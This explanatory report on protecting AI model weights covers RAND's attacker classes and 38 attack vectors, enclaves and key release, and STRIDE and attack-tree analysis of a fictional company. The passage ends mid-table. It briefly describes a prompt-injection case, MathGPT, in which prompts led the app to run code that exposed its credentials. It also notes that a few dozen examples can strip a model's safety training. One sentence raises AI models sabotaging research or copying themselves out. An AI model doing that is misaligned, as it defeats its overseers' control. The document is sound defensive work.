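# Threat modelling for model-weight security: leaked credentials, forced restarts and single points of failure

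## What model-weight security protects, and against whom

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. When a large language model answers a question, the computer multiplies the user's input through successive layers of these numbers to produce an output. The largest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The weights are stored on disk as ordinary but very large files. Model-weight security means stopping anyone from copying, altering or destroying those files without permission.

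*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why the weights deserve more protection than most other parts of an AI system. They are the product of the computing power, data and research that go into training. Training cost a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to figures RAND took from Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the architecture (the layout of the model's calculations), which the structure of the files may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. Running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words) in 2024. The stolen copy is identical to the original, so it performs just as well. The owner cannot recall it or switch it off, and nothing looks missing because the owner's own files are still in place.

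Most of the safeguards stop working once the weights are stolen. Prompt filters, usage logs and account bans run on the owner's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The model's training to refuse certain requests is in the weights, but a little further training (fine-tuning) can undo it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites experiments in which one team removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Another team did this kind of removal with roughly a hundred training examples. Those models are old, but newer defences have not solved the problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes are enough.

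The same paper objects that closed models have this weakness too, which is partly true. Researchers have stripped the protections from a closed model through the fine-tuning service its developer offered to customers. But a developer can watch such a service and shut it down, which nobody can do with a copy on a thief's own machines. The thief could also distribute a stripped version at scale, as the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns.

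Model-weight security protects confidentiality (nobody copies the weights), integrity (nobody changes them) and availability (they are there when needed). A case from November 2026 shows that integrity can fail even when the weights are public. Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to open models, disclosed that an intruder had replaced the DeepSeek model behind one of its services with a modified copy for 53 hours. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the copy refused almost nothing but scored the same as the original on two capability benchmarks. Anyone could already download the original weights, but customers were still getting a different model from the one they had paid for, and a capability test would not have revealed the swap.

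A threat model is a written account of all this for one particular system. It has to answer five questions:

1. What needs protecting? The finished weights, certainly, but also every backup and half-trained copy, and the keys that unlock them.
2. From whom? A bored hobbyist and a foreign intelligence service call for very different defences.
3. By which routes could an attacker get there? An attack path is a sequence of steps from a starting position, such as an employee's laptop, to the weights.
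4. What stops each route? The answer often lies at a trust boundary, a line in the system across which one side should not rely on the other without checking.
5. How would anyone know, either that a defence works or that somebody has got past it?

The third and fourth questions need a separate answer for each attack route. RAND listed 38 attack vectors and stressed that heavy spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. An attacker can steal the weights from a single forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server, even if the rest of the system is well protected.

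### Training and serving

What needs protecting, and against whom, differs a good deal between training a model and serving it. During training the weights change constantly. A large run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and machines fail, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy from which the run can resume. Each checkpoint contains a full set of weights, and a late one may be nearly as valuable as the finished model. The training software must be able to write the weights as well as read them, and researchers often want to inspect or modify them.

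Serving, also called inference or deployment, begins once the weights are fixed. Many machines load the same files into memory and answer users' requests. The software only has to read the weights, which makes it easier to lock down, but it constantly takes input from strangers. Customers also expect the service to stay up, which limits how far a company can isolate the machines.

RAND adds three further settings: research on trained models, internal use by the developer's staff, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own equipment. The last is awkward to secure because the weights sit in a building that their owner does not control.

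### Attackers and security levels

A threat model needs a scale of attackers to specify whom the weights are being protected against. The usual one is RAND's five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, each paired with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should withstand it. The table condenses the definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

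| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Typical actors | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working opportunistically | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
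| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, not the organisations that run them. The top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and they save OC5 efforts for a handful of targets. The dollar figures tend to make states look less threatening than they are, because a state that has already built its tools and its network of access pays very little extra to use them again.

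OC3 groups outside criminal gangs with senior researchers who hold a grudge, because defending against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. As a result, SL2 does not cover insiders at all, and a company that meets it in full may still have little to stop its own staff from stealing the weights.

A system can meet a security level and still be breached. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" the matching attackers, and SL5 only as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

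The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to change that by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), takes the OC5 attacker as its main adversary. Such an attacker has the equivalent of about 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with access that a state has built up over decades. The task force wrote the draft mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research. It expects that such a laboratory's models would be worth more for the research they do inside the company than for anything the company sells, which would give states strong reasons to steal them, or to sabotage them so that a rival could not benefit.

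The things to protect include the most capable models, the research and software that would help a rival build similar ones, the inputs that an attacker might poison and the outputs that an attacker might learn from. Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models as possible insider threats, because they might sabotage research or try to copy themselves to outside systems. The draft has no measures specific to that threat, although many of the defences against states would help.

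Few companies need to plan for this adversary today. The draft is still useful to companies that may need SL5 later, because it focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chip features.

### Credentials, keys and enclaves

Most defences in a threat model work by deciding who or what may read the weights. A credential is anything that proves identity or grants access, such as a password, a token, an API key (a string that a program presents when it calls a service), a certificate, or a signing key that vouches for software. Computers generally cannot tell the rightful holder of a credential from someone who has stolen it.

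Encryption at rest scrambles the weight files on disk, so a stolen drive or a copied file is useless without the decryption key. The key then needs protection, so companies usually keep it in a key management service (KMS), which checks each request to use the key against a policy and logs the request.

In practice, a model cannot run while its weights are encrypted. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for AI at this scale. The serving machine therefore has to hold the unencrypted weights in memory, where an attacker who controls its operating system could ordinarily read them.

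A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is meant to prevent that. It is an area of a machine whose memory the hardware isolates, so that even the operating system cannot look inside, and it switches off the debugging tools that engineers normally use to watch a program run. The enclave gets the decryption key in a series of steps:

1. As the enclave starts, the hardware measures the code it loads, producing a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes.
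2. The hardware signs those measurements with a built-in key. The signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The enclave sends the attestation to the KMS along with its request to decrypt the weights.
4. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with those its policy allows. If they match, it lets the enclave decrypt. This step is key release.

An attacker who steals the encrypted files, or even takes over the machine around the enclave, should be unable to read the weights. But attestation shows only that the approved code is running, not that it is safe, and a flaw in that code could still leak the weights. An attacker with the hardware's signing key could also forge attestations, and one who can edit the KMS policy can approve different code.

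The chips matter too. AI models run mostly on accelerators, processors separate from the machine's main one, and the protection has to extend to them. Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators memory isolation still relies on an enclave in the main processor, and that commercial products generally make no promise against an attacker with physical access. (Their draft also uses the term "Weight Enclave" for something else, an isolated network zone inside a single building.)

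### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) says there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is in slight tension with RAND's earlier statement that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. The two were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaks appear to have started with people who had legitimate access, so whether they count as theft depends on the definition. Either way, they matter for a threat model because the weights got out.

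No confirmed theft of weights seems to have come to light since, although attackers have come close to where weights might be kept. In October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, and took billing data and secrets (credentials that programs use). Later that month intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and took datasets and "other AI-related data", according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). That phrase is vague, but Greig does not report that any weights were taken.

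The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because skilled intruders often stay hidden for years. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovers a theft may also have reasons not to disclose it.

News reports often confuse weight theft with two other problems. One is unauthorised use, in which an attacker with a stolen credential sends requests to a model that stays on its owner's or host's servers. Google's security researchers call a common form of this "LLMjacking", and Greig quotes their finding that fraudulent charges in some incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day. The misuse ends when the victim revokes the credential.

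The other is distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's answers. The second model resembles the first but isn't a copy, and the imitator still has to supply a model and the computing power to train it. Leaks can make this cheaper. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move a model's reasoning traces, its intermediate working, from one model to another. RAND includes distillation among its attack vectors because its study covered mimicry as well as theft. The two need largely different defences. Encrypting the weight files doesn't stop a customer from saving the model's answers. One defence against that is to limit suspicious queries, which doesn't help once a thief has the files.

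## Mapping the training and serving systems

A threat model should start with a map of the system, because a component missing from the map will also be missing from every attack path. The weights are the easiest place to begin. The map should show every copy of them, whether on a disk, in a machine's memory or on a backup drive, along with the key that opens each encrypted copy and every person or program that can use that key. It should also show the credentials and the systems that issue them, since anyone who can issue a login can also use it. It should then cover every control that can stop, start or reload something, such as power switches, deployment tools and the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines. The last step is to draw the trust boundaries and note what checks the traffic at each one.

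Some boundaries have no check. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes five boundaries in a typical hosted AI service. Four separate customers from the interface, customers who share machines from each other, customers from the provider, and the provider from its suppliers. The fifth lies within the text the model reads, and should separate the developer's instructions from users' input and from outside material such as web pages. But the model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in current models enforces the separation. If a model can use tools, the map should assume that anyone whose text reaches the model may be able to use those tools.

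A trust boundary can also run through a company, so labelling a whole company "trusted" on a map is usually too coarse. *C8s* (2026) describes a way to run enclaves under Kubernetes, which starts, stops and places programs across many machines. The design relies on the company that houses the hardware to keep it physically safe, but not to run the software that divides each machine among its users. It also treats the workload owner's privileged staff as untrusted.

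### A fictional deployment

Larkfield is a fictional company with round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. It trains one language model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) and sells access to it over the internet. It has:

- one training cluster, which saves checkpoints of 14 TB each;
- 50 serving hosts, each of which loads its own 1 TB copy of the model into an enclave;
- one KMS, which holds the keys to the checkpoints and the serving copy;
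- one identity provider, which checks the logins of staff and programs;
- one build pipeline, which turns source code into the software that the cluster and the hosts run;
- an outbound allowance of 4 MB/s, shared by all the systems that hold weights. Over the 86,400 seconds of a day, that comes to about 346 GB.

When all the hosts are running, 50 unencrypted copies of the model are in their memory, in addition to the encrypted file they loaded. Exfiltrating one serving copy at 4 MB/s would take just under three days.

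The serving copy is 1 TB because Larkfield stores each parameter in a single byte. A checkpoint is 14 times larger because training needs more than the weights. The usual method does most of its calculations with 16-bit numbers but also keeps 32-bit records, so that very small values don't vanish in rounding. It also needs the records of the optimiser, the part of the training software that decides how far to change each weight. The most common optimisers belong to a family called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, add these up as follows:

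| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights used in calculations | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's running average of recent changes (first moment) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's running average of their squares (second moment) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

*LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, with a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. The optimiser state is essential for resuming training, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), but a thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 2 TB of 16-bit weights.

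One checkpoint usually needs several entries on the map, one for each place it is stored, because different people and programs can reach each place. The cluster splits the model across many accelerators, and each saves its own part, which may go to more than one place. Han and colleagues' system keeps frequent small updates in each machine's own memory and in a neighbouring machine's memory, and sends full copies to remote storage less often. Some other systems keep full snapshots in memory as well.

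### Four questions for every component

Larkfield's security team asks four questions about each component: can it read the weights, can it obtain the key, can it restart anything, and what happens when it fails? The first question has to cover components that can read the weights only in small pieces. RAND gives the example of code that returns one weight at a time, which an engineer could run repeatedly to get them all.

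| Component | Can it read the weights? | Can it obtain the key? | Can it restart anything? | What happens when it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Yes, unencrypted in memory | Yes, to save and load checkpoints | Yes, its own run | Training stops, then resumes from a checkpoint |
| Checkpoint storage | Encrypted files only | No | No | Training can continue, but a crash may cost more progress |
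| Serving storage | Encrypted file only | No | No | Running hosts continue; restarted hosts have nothing to load |
| Enclave on each serving host | Yes | Yes, after attestation | No | One host drops out and 49 share the work |
| Loader program on each serving host | Encrypted file only | No, though it relays the enclave's traffic to the KMS | Yes, the enclave on its host | That host drops out |
| Public interface | No, only prompts and answers | No | No | Customers cannot reach the model |
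| Scheduler | Not directly | Not directly | Yes, every host and training job | Running jobs continue, but nothing replaces a failed one |
| Administration console | Indirectly, by changing what runs | Indirectly, if its user may edit the KMS policy | Yes, everything | Staff cannot make changes or repairs |
| KMS | No | It holds the key | No, but a restart cannot finish without it | Running enclaves continue; restarted ones cannot decrypt |
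| Identity provider | Indirectly, through staff logins | Indirectly, through staff logins | Indirectly, through staff logins | Staff and programs cannot log in |
| Build pipeline | Indirectly, through the code it produces | Indirectly, through the code it produces | Yes, by releasing a new version | No updates, including security fixes |

The "indirectly" answers are the easiest to get wrong. Code from Larkfield's build pipeline runs inside the enclaves, next to the unencrypted weights, but a quick review would mark the pipeline harmless because it never opens a weight file. Similarly, an attacker who controls the identity provider can log in as an employee who is allowed to use a decryption key, even though the provider never handles one.

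The answers about failure show which components depend on each other. Larkfield's KMS could be down for an hour without customers noticing, as long as no host restarted in that time. The answers also depend on how much fails at once. Han and colleagues distinguish a software crash, which leaves the machine's memory intact, from a hardware failure, which wipes it. A rack failure, such as a power cut, takes out several machines at once. In their system, a neighbouring machine in the same rack holds the second copy, so only the remote copy survives. Larkfield therefore has to ask what happens when a rack or power supply fails, as well as when a program does.

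Credentials also need entries, each with a note of what it opens. These include staff logins, customers' API keys, the tokens that programs use and the key that signs Larkfield's software. A customer's API key should get answers from the model and nothing else, and this is worth checking.

### The data plane and the control plane

The scheduler and the administration console belong to the control plane, the set of administration interfaces through which someone can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure services. The data plane carries and processes the data itself, in this case weights, prompts and answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that control-plane settings include security policies, and that a cloud provider may keep its staff out of customers' machines but still give those staff access to the control plane.

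People drawing a map tend to follow the weights, so they map the data plane well but the control plane badly. An attacker with access to Larkfield's administration console could copy a serving host's storage, change the program it starts, or switch it off, all without logging in to the host. Some providers promise to limit their own access. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro servers to give its operators no access, and an outside firm has reviewed that claim. Customers can rarely check such a promise themselves, so the map should record it as an assumption.

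### RAND's five environments

A company may hold the same weights in several environments, each with its own users and rules. RAND considers five: training, research, internal deployment, public API deployment and on-premises deployment. Larkfield has the first four.

The research environment is often the hardest to restrict, because researchers want to run code that nobody has reviewed. RAND suggests having them work through reviewed functions that make copying the weights difficult, run any code behind a strict cap on output, or use an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave. Larkfield has done none of this yet, and its researchers run their own code on the training cluster.

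If staff use the model internally to do research, it will write and run code, so the map has to show where that code runs and what it can reach.

The provider runs the model, the serving software and the public API, and customers see only the API. Besides answering questions, the API may give customers the likelihood of each token and let them fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning often produces adapters, small sets of extra weights that Zhou and colleagues count among the provider's most valuable assets, so the map needs to include each adapter file.

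The map changes when a model is deployed on premises. Private deployments, in which the customer controls or audits the machines, are common in finance, health care and government. If Larkfield sold one to a bank, the map would include the bank's administrators, consoles and backup system, all outside the boundary around the weights. It would also include a new connection from the bank's enclaves to Larkfield's KMS.

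### Weight Enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues propose a far more closed design for SL5. Their SL5 Network is air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. Weight Enclaves within it hold the most capable models and every system that needs direct access to them, including those for training, inference, fine-tuning and research into what happens inside a model. Each Weight Enclave occupies a single facility and may not have a direct network connection to another.

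Only software on an approved list may run in a Weight Enclave, and it must first be tested and signed. The draft bans interactive coding there, in which an engineer types a command and sees the result at once. AI models write and run their own experiments elsewhere in the SL5 Network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. Hardware limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, and transfers too large for that limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

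This design excludes Larkfield's serving hosts because the public can't reach anything on the SL5 Network. The draft covers development, training and internal use. RAND left a similar gap in 2024, when it exempted production use from the complete isolation it wanted at SL5 and called for new hardware to serve models securely. A company that sells access over the internet can't bring its public service up to SL5 just by copying the Weight Enclave.

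The training cluster could move into one, but the drawbacks would be considerable. Larkfield's researchers could no longer try out code next to the weights, and an engineer facing a failed run would have to write a diagnostic program, then wait for someone to test and sign it. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures of this kind, which slow down work and collaboration. Some thought the weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access to them. Others called such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

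Training across several sites is harder. In ordinary distributed training, groups of machines work on different data and combine their proposed changes to the weights after every step. For Larkfield, one full set of changes in 16-bit numbers would be 2 TB, which would take nearly six days to send out at 4 MB/s. A whole checkpoint would take about 40 days. Couriers with encrypted drives would be faster, but still too slow to exchange data after every step.

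Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may make multi-site training infeasible. They speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might exchange changes once a day on physical media. The draft does allow encrypted links between sites in the wider SL5 Network, with at least two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. Whether even this would protect long-distance links against a state attacker is an open question. The draft also leaves open how low the outbound limit should be, and whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Larkfield has only one cluster, so it could accept the single-site rule for now, but it should decide whether to keep the rule before it signs a contract for a second cluster.

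### What maps leave out

Maps made from design documents tend to omit whatever people added later for convenience. The public examples RAND collected mostly involve customer records and internal files, but the same habits would expose weights.

Maps often omit backups. Uber kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment outside its main service, and attackers found them. Comparing the map with the amount of storage in use often reveals a missing backup. If Larkfield keeps ten checkpoints and one serving copy, those files should take up 141 TB. If its storage holds 200 TB of model files, 59 TB of them are missing from the map.

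Larkfield's map should also include backups that hold no weights, such as those of engineers' laptops, because they can contain credentials. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data through an access token that covered more than its creators intended. The data included backups of employees' workstations, which contained passwords and keys.

Researchers also make copies for debugging and forget to delete them, and training runs leave old checkpoints behind. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add the unencrypted weights that exist between the end of training and encryption for serving. Opening an encrypted copy may reveal it, because the KMS log will list a request from a machine that isn't on the map. Opening an unencrypted copy leaves no such trace, so Larkfield has to search its network for it. From SL2, RAND expects companies either to search regularly for copies that break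 the storage rules or to prevent people from making them. At SL3, it allows the weights to exist only in a few centrally managed places.

Logs normally contain text, but a crash can put model weights in them. When a program crashes, the system may save a dump of its memory, and on the training cluster that memory contains weights. The sign is a file of many gigabytes in a logging system that much of the company can read. An enclave should block such dumps unless it was started in debug mode. If the KMS releases a key to an enclave in that mode, an attacker can probably also decrypt the weights outside the enclave.

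Maps of these systems often omit contractors' access because another department arranged it. The attackers who breached the retailer Target broke into a heating and air-conditioning supplier, then used its access to Target's network. Larkfield can compare the suppliers its finance team pays with the outside accounts in its identity provider. A supplier that works on the systems but has no such account is probably getting in some other way, perhaps with a shared password.

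Many maps omit administration consoles because these come bundled with other software and nobody chose to install them. Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left Kubernetes consoles open to the internet without a password. Scanning the company's own addresses from outside will find consoles exposed in this way. A restart in the logs that no control on the map could have caused may be a sign of a console that only insiders can reach.

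Emergency access is harder to find, because people seldom use it and the logs may contain no record of it. Experts told RAND that a few individuals, sometimes in the legal department, may hold "break glass" access to every relevant encryption key, even in systems with several layers of defence. The mapper may have to ask the operations and legal teams what they would do if the KMS rejected all requests outside working hours.

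## Listing attack paths and ranking them

Larkfield's map shows where the weights are, but not how an attacker would get to them. The security team can look for attack paths by working through a published catalogue of attacks, by examining each component in turn, or by starting from the theft and reasoning backwards. Each method misses paths that another would find.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

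An attack vector is a single technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights. RAND compiled its list of 38 vectors from published material and interviews with 32 experts. RAND included a vector if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public attacks that used it.

RAND then scored each vector for each attacker class, from 1 (at most a 20% chance of success) to 5 (over 80%). For each vector, the table lists the weakest class with more than a 20% chance and the weakest class with more than a 60% chance. RAND considers a vector feasible once the chance exceeds 20%. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not know about.

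| Category | Vector | Over 20% from | Over 60% from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Known flaws with a patch available | OC1 | OC2 |
| | Known flaws without a full patch | OC1 | OC4 |
| | Individual zero-days | OC2 | OC3 |
| | Zero-days at scale | OC3 | OC4 |
| Compromising credentials | Social engineering (tricking staff) | OC1 | OC2 |
| | Guessing or cracking passwords | OC1 | OC5 |
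| | Exposed credentials | OC1 | OC3 |
| | Expanding access already gained | OC1 | OC3 |
| Undermining access control | Flaws in encryption or authentication | OC3 | None |
| | Deliberate backdoors | OC4 | None |
| | Flaws in access control code | OC3 | OC5 |
| | Secrets that undermine a whole protocol | OC3 | None |
| Bypassing access control | Misconfiguration | OC1 | None |
| | Less secure copies | OC1 | OC4 |
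| | Less secure ways to log in | OC3 | OC5 |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software and hardware | OC2 | OC3 |
| | Tampering with the machine-learning supply chain | OC2 | OC3 |
| | Prompts that trigger code | OC1 | OC3 |
| | Model extraction (working out weights from answers) | OC4 | None |
| | Distillation | OC3 | None |
| Access to data or networks | Reaching air-gapped networks | OC3 | OC5 |
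| | Side channels, such as power use or radio emissions | OC4 | None |
| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | OC3 | OC4 |
| Physical access | Direct access to sensitive machines | OC3 | OC5 |
| | Planted portable devices | OC1 | OC3 |
| | Devices in other places, such as homes | OC3 | OC4 |
| | Defeating locks, cameras and alarms | OC4 | OC5 |
| | Breaking into protected hardware | OC4 | None |
| | Armed break-in | OC4 | OC5 |
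| | Military takeover | OC5 | None |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment | OC2 | OC3 |
| | Outside code and infrastructure | OC2 | OC3 |
| | Vendors with access to information | OC3 | OC5 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation | OC3 | OC3 |
| | Extortion | OC3 | OC3 |
| | Placing a candidate in a job | OC4 | OC5 |
| | Leverage over the organisation | OC4 | OC5 |
| | Access the organisation approves | OC3 | OC5 |

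Ten attack vectors are feasible for amateurs, and 29 are feasible for OC3, the class of criminal groups and insiders. Eight more become feasible at OC4, and only military takeover requires OC5.

To run unauthorised code, an attacker usually has to exploit a software flaw. In Operation Triangulation, attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security firm. A zero-day costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million. A state with access to dozens of zero-days can defeat monitoring software and layered defences that might stop someone with only one or two.

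Much weaker attackers can steal credentials, and one stolen credential often leads to another. The intruders who attacked the Sands casino company broke into a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior engineer's credentials and used them to reach the rest of the network.

Undermining the system that checks credentials is harder. In 2011 attackers breached DigiNotar, which issued the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites, and used false certificates to expose the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users. Bypassing access control can be much simpler, as when a thief took a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept copies of records on 17.5 million people.

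The AI-specific category includes attacks through the prompt. The application MathGPT used a language model to turn maths questions into Python code. An attacker wrote prompts that led it to run code exposing its environment variables, settings that often contain credentials. Expert opinions on the difficulty of model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Researchers have recovered one component, the embedding matrix, from several OpenAI models through ordinary API access.

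An air-gapped network may not stay isolated. One expert told RAND that air-gapped classified networks had about 300 unintended communications a year. Physical attacks can be simple. Attackers posing as overnight janitors at a London branch of the Sumitomo Mitsui bank installed devices to record what staff typed.

Supply chain attacks reach a company through something it buys or borrows. In 2018 an attacker hid malicious code in a dependency of a popular open-source package, and it spread through 8 million downloads before anyone noticed. Human intelligence means recruiting or pressuring people. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, after recruiters approached her because of her political views. Recruiters don't have to reveal who they work for, and RAND suggests that they could appeal to an AI company's employee who wants AI progress to slow down.

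RAND scored attacks against an average technology company with SL1 security, and counted an attack as successful if it helped the attacker towards the weights, even if other attacks were needed to finish the theft. Each score describes the most capable attackers in a class, so an OC3 score may fit a criminal gang better than a disgruntled employee. Experts agreed more about digital attacks than about physical, supply chain or human ones. The scores date from 2024, and RAND expected that seven of the vectors could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five of the AI-specific ones. Larkfield should review the scores for those seven first.

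A catalogue helps a team find attacks it would not have thought of, but it doesn't describe the team's own system. It also lists individual techniques, whereas Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real attackers usually combine several. RAND's list covers only theft, so it leaves out attacks that only damage a model or stop the service. It has no separate entry for a forced restart. The closest it has is a remark that attackers might disrupt a critical service so that staff, in a hurry to fix it, connect debugging equipment to an isolated system.

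### Questioning each component with STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, recommended it to all product teams at Microsoft. The analyst draws a diagram of the system and asks which threats apply to each part. Larkfield's answers for its KMS might look like this:

| Threat | Meaning | Example at Larkfield's KMS |
|---|---|---|
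| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | An attacker's program poses as an approved enclave |
| Tampering | Changing data or code | Someone edits the policy to approve different code |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | An administrator denies making that edit, and the log cannot settle it |
| Information disclosure | Revealing something private | The KMS exposes a decryption key |
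| Denial of service | Making something unavailable | The KMS goes down, so restarted hosts cannot decrypt the weights |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A program that may only request decryption gains the right to edit the policy |

This version is called STRIDE per element, and *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes it as practical for people who are not security experts. Microsoft had previously asked staff to brainstorm, and found that brainstorming worked much better with some structure.

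Running programs are open to all six threats, but stored data is normally open only to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. Larkfield's map has eleven components, nine of them running programs and two of them storage, so the team has 60 questions to answer (9 × 6 + 2 × 3). The connections between components, and the people who use them, add more questions.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply the method to a system for publishing digital newspapers. The students did not find it difficult, but it took them a fair amount of time and they overlooked many threats. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), participants found fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats of the other four kinds. There may simply have been fewer to find, but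 Larkfield should check those two rows again.

The categories also overlap. As Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* points out, someone who gains extra privileges may use them to tamper with data. Teams shouldn't spend long arguing over which category a threat belongs in, as long as it is on the list.

A bigger problem is that analysts apply STRIDE to one component at a time. Larkfield's analyst would probably record a forced restart as denial of service, estimate the cost of an hour's outage and move on. The checklist doesn't prompt the analyst to ask whether the host might restart into old software, or whether the KMS would then give that software the key. Bribery is easy to miss too, because an engineer who sells access isn't impersonating anyone or gaining new rights.

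### Working backwards from the theft

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top, the ways of achieving it below, and the ways of achieving each of those below that (Schneier, 1999, *Attack Trees*). The attacker needs only one of the branches under an OR node, but all of the branches under an AND node.

Larkfield's goal node is "the weights have left". For that to happen, somebody must have had a readable copy and must have got it out of the building or the network. A readable copy requires either the decryption key or control of code that runs next to the unencrypted weights. Continuing backwards from there gives three paths, among others:

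- The weights have left (AND: the attacker needs both 1 and 2)
  - 1. The attacker reaches readable weights (OR: any path is enough)
    - Path A: a leaked token gives access to the KMS (0.3), AND the attacker edits the key policy to approve other code (0.5)
    - Path B: a forced restart brings a host back up in old, flawed software (0.2), AND the KMS still releases the key to it (0.5)
    - Path C: the attacker compromises the build pipeline (0.1), AND the malicious code runs inside the enclave (0.8)
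  - 2. The attacker copies the weights out without being stopped (0.4)

The numbers are probabilities, which the next part of this section uses, but the tree is useful even without them. Schneier's example was PGP, an email encryption program. An attacker could far more easily record the user's typing or alter the program on the user's computer than break its encryption, yet people worried about the length of its keys. Similarly, stronger encryption of the weight files would block none of the three paths in Larkfield's tree, because in each one the attacker gets the key or gets code into a place where the weights are already decrypted.

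Attack trees are hard to build well. Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, warns that a tree may omit a whole group of attacks if it starts from the wrong goals, and that nobody can know how many branches it should have. A tree for a safe might cover every way of learning the combination but leave out freezing the metal with liquid nitrogen and then hitting it with a hammer. Each tree also covers only the goal at its top, so Larkfield would need another tree for sabotage, in which the weights never leave.

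Shostack suggests marking an attack that existing defences prevent, instead of deleting it, so later readers know someone considered it. He also advises against building a tree as a group. One team analysing US elections tried to sort its threats this way and failed, so individuals did it instead.

There is little evidence that any one method is best. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security* (2024) cites an experiment in which attack trees revealed more threats than misuse cases (written accounts of how someone could abuse a system), but the difference was not statistically significant. Combining methods seems sensible because they have different weaknesses. *strideSEA* (2025) uses STRIDE categories to organise the branches of attack trees, which otherwise quickly become unwieldy. Larkfield could build its tree first, then check it against the 60 STRIDE questions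 and RAND's vectors.

### Calculating the chance of theft

Each number in the tree is the team's estimate of the chance that one serious OC3 operation completes a step, assuming it has completed the steps before. Multiplying along a path gives the chance that the whole path succeeds:

| Path | Reaching the weights | Copying them out | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaked token, then policy edit | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
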